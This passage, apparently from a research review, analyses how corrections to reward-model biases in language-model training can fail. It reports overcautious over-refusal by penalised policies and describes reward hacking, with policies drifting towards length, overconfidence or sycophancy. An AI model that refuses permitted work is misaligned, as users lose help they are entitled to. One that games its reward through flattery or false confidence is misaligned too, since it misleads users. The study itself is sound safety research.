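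The tests on policies are therefore more informative. Using one edited reward model for both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning made answers less wordy and less sycophantic, with comparable quality, according to Claude Sonnet 5. This does not necessarily contradict the failure on sycophancy above, because the two studies measured different things. A general fall in sycophancy can include less agreement with users who are right.

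### When a correction passes its own check

Lamparth and colleagues compared calibration with direction removal on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. For each of 512 general prompts, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's picks against the original model's.

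| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute (Llama 8B) | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork (Llama 8B) | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
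| Skywork (Qwen 0.6B) | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation it targets, which is pooled across all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-$n$ only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.1 to the score among answers to one prompt, while the pooled slope is 0.3 because prompts that call for long answers tend to get high scores. Subtracting the pooled slope then turns a bonus of 0.1 into a penalty of 0.2.

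On school mathematics the error went the other way, and all five calibrated models favoured longer solutions to the same problem. Harder problems probably get longer and worse solutions. That would make the pooled slope negative, so subtracting it would add a bonus for length.

Direction removal did better overall, but the Allen Institute's model made worse picks after it, even though the model's correlation moved almost to zero. That model had no length bonus on these prompts before the correction, and a correlation of zero doesn't guarantee better choices. The team that made the comparison also includes the developers of direction removal, and it ran calibration at a single untuned setting, as calibration's developers had.

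### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Suppressing one bias can also push the policy towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against Skywork's Llama-based reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another. The reward was

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100},$$

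with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer 50 tokens longer than another loses 4 points.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where the policy writes its own answer to a trivia question and states the probability that the answer is right. The row "Right above wrong" again shows the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

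| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right above wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

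The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at $\lambda = 8$ the policy was also wrong more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence much, so reinforcement learning alone is not the cause. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to reduced hedging. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and this reward model, like the other four in the section on confident tone, already scores hedged answers lower. Because all five share this bias, an ensemble of them would probably not have prevented the shift.

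The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence, and less hedging doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or whether the penalised policies more often declined to answer.

The size of the penalty matters too. Without it, answers grew by only 12 tokens, so there was little length growth to correct. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long as before training, and the fall in accuracy was within the noise. The clear harm appeared at $\lambda = 8$, which pushed answers well below their original length. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that four seeds were too few to detect the harm at $\lambda = 4$, but the results are equally consistent with only an excessive penalty being harmful.

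Even at $\lambda = 8$ the estimate of the effect is imprecise. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without the penalty, so the seeds must have differed widely. The demonstration also used only one small policy, trained with one reward model on one set of prompts, with answers of at most 256 tokens. Larger policies might respond differently.

Evidence from other settings suggests that the substitute can vary. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and quality still declined late in training as the policies became over-cautious and refused too much. The researchers did not measure whether policies trained without the penalty refused less.

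Sycophancy is another possible substitute. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although that did not happen in the GRPO experiment.

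### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the matter

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training then moves the policy towards other answers, where the features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that successful removal, substitution and overcorrection can all look identical on the fixed set.

Take two unwanted features, length and confidence, and suppose that only accuracy matters. Measure all three in standard deviations, and let the reward be their sum. The correction removes length:

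$$r = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{accuracy}, \qquad r' = \text{confidence} + \text{accuracy}.$$

In the checking set, the three are uncorrelated. The correction lowers the score's correlation with length from 0.58 to zero and raises its correlation with accuracy from 0.58 to 0.71, so it looks like a clear improvement.

Now train a policy. If the features of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed, the closed-form optimum moves the average of each feature $f$ by $\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)/\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes that average by

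$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, \text{length})}{\beta}.$$

This depends on how length varies with the other features in the starting policy's answers, which can't be measured from the checking set. The table shows four starting policies with $\beta = 1$.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
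| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the checking set are the same in all four rows, so any statistic computed from that set is the same too. More examples of the same kind don't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in the set.

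The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In a study by Wen and colleagues (2025) that Lamparth and colleagues cite, reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. A fixed check is a useful guide, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a correction works.

The proof also assumes that the checking set differs from the starting policy's answers. A developer who knows $\beta$ can sample answers from that policy and weight each one by $\exp(r'/\beta)$ to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

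The definition of substitution is broader than its name suggests, because it includes any change in another unwanted feature, in either direction, when true quality fails to improve. If length and confidence were positively correlated in the starting policy, removing length would make the policy less confident, and that would still count as substitution.

### Testing the trained policy

A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measuring the change in true quality and in every other unwanted feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these changes define the outcomes. The method is hard to apply in practice because it requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of features.

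None of the 30 surveyed works reported this evidence. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for calibration and direction removal that finding comes from the comparison above. Twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features, including the work on ensembles by Eisenstein and colleagues and two methods from the previous section, RRM and Crome. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. Some of these methods may well have worked, but their published results don't rule out substitution. None of the studies measured the trained policies' confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

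Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the original and corrected rewards through best-of-$n$ or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer should track length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum, and measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. Passing this test rules out substitution only among the features measured.

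They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$, so a correction that shrinks the scores can change the policy through the change in scale alone.

If quality falls, the developer should repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality. The GRPO experiment tried only two penalties above zero, and neither improved accuracy on TriviaQA. Runs with $\lambda$ at 1 or 2 would show whether a milder penalty does better.
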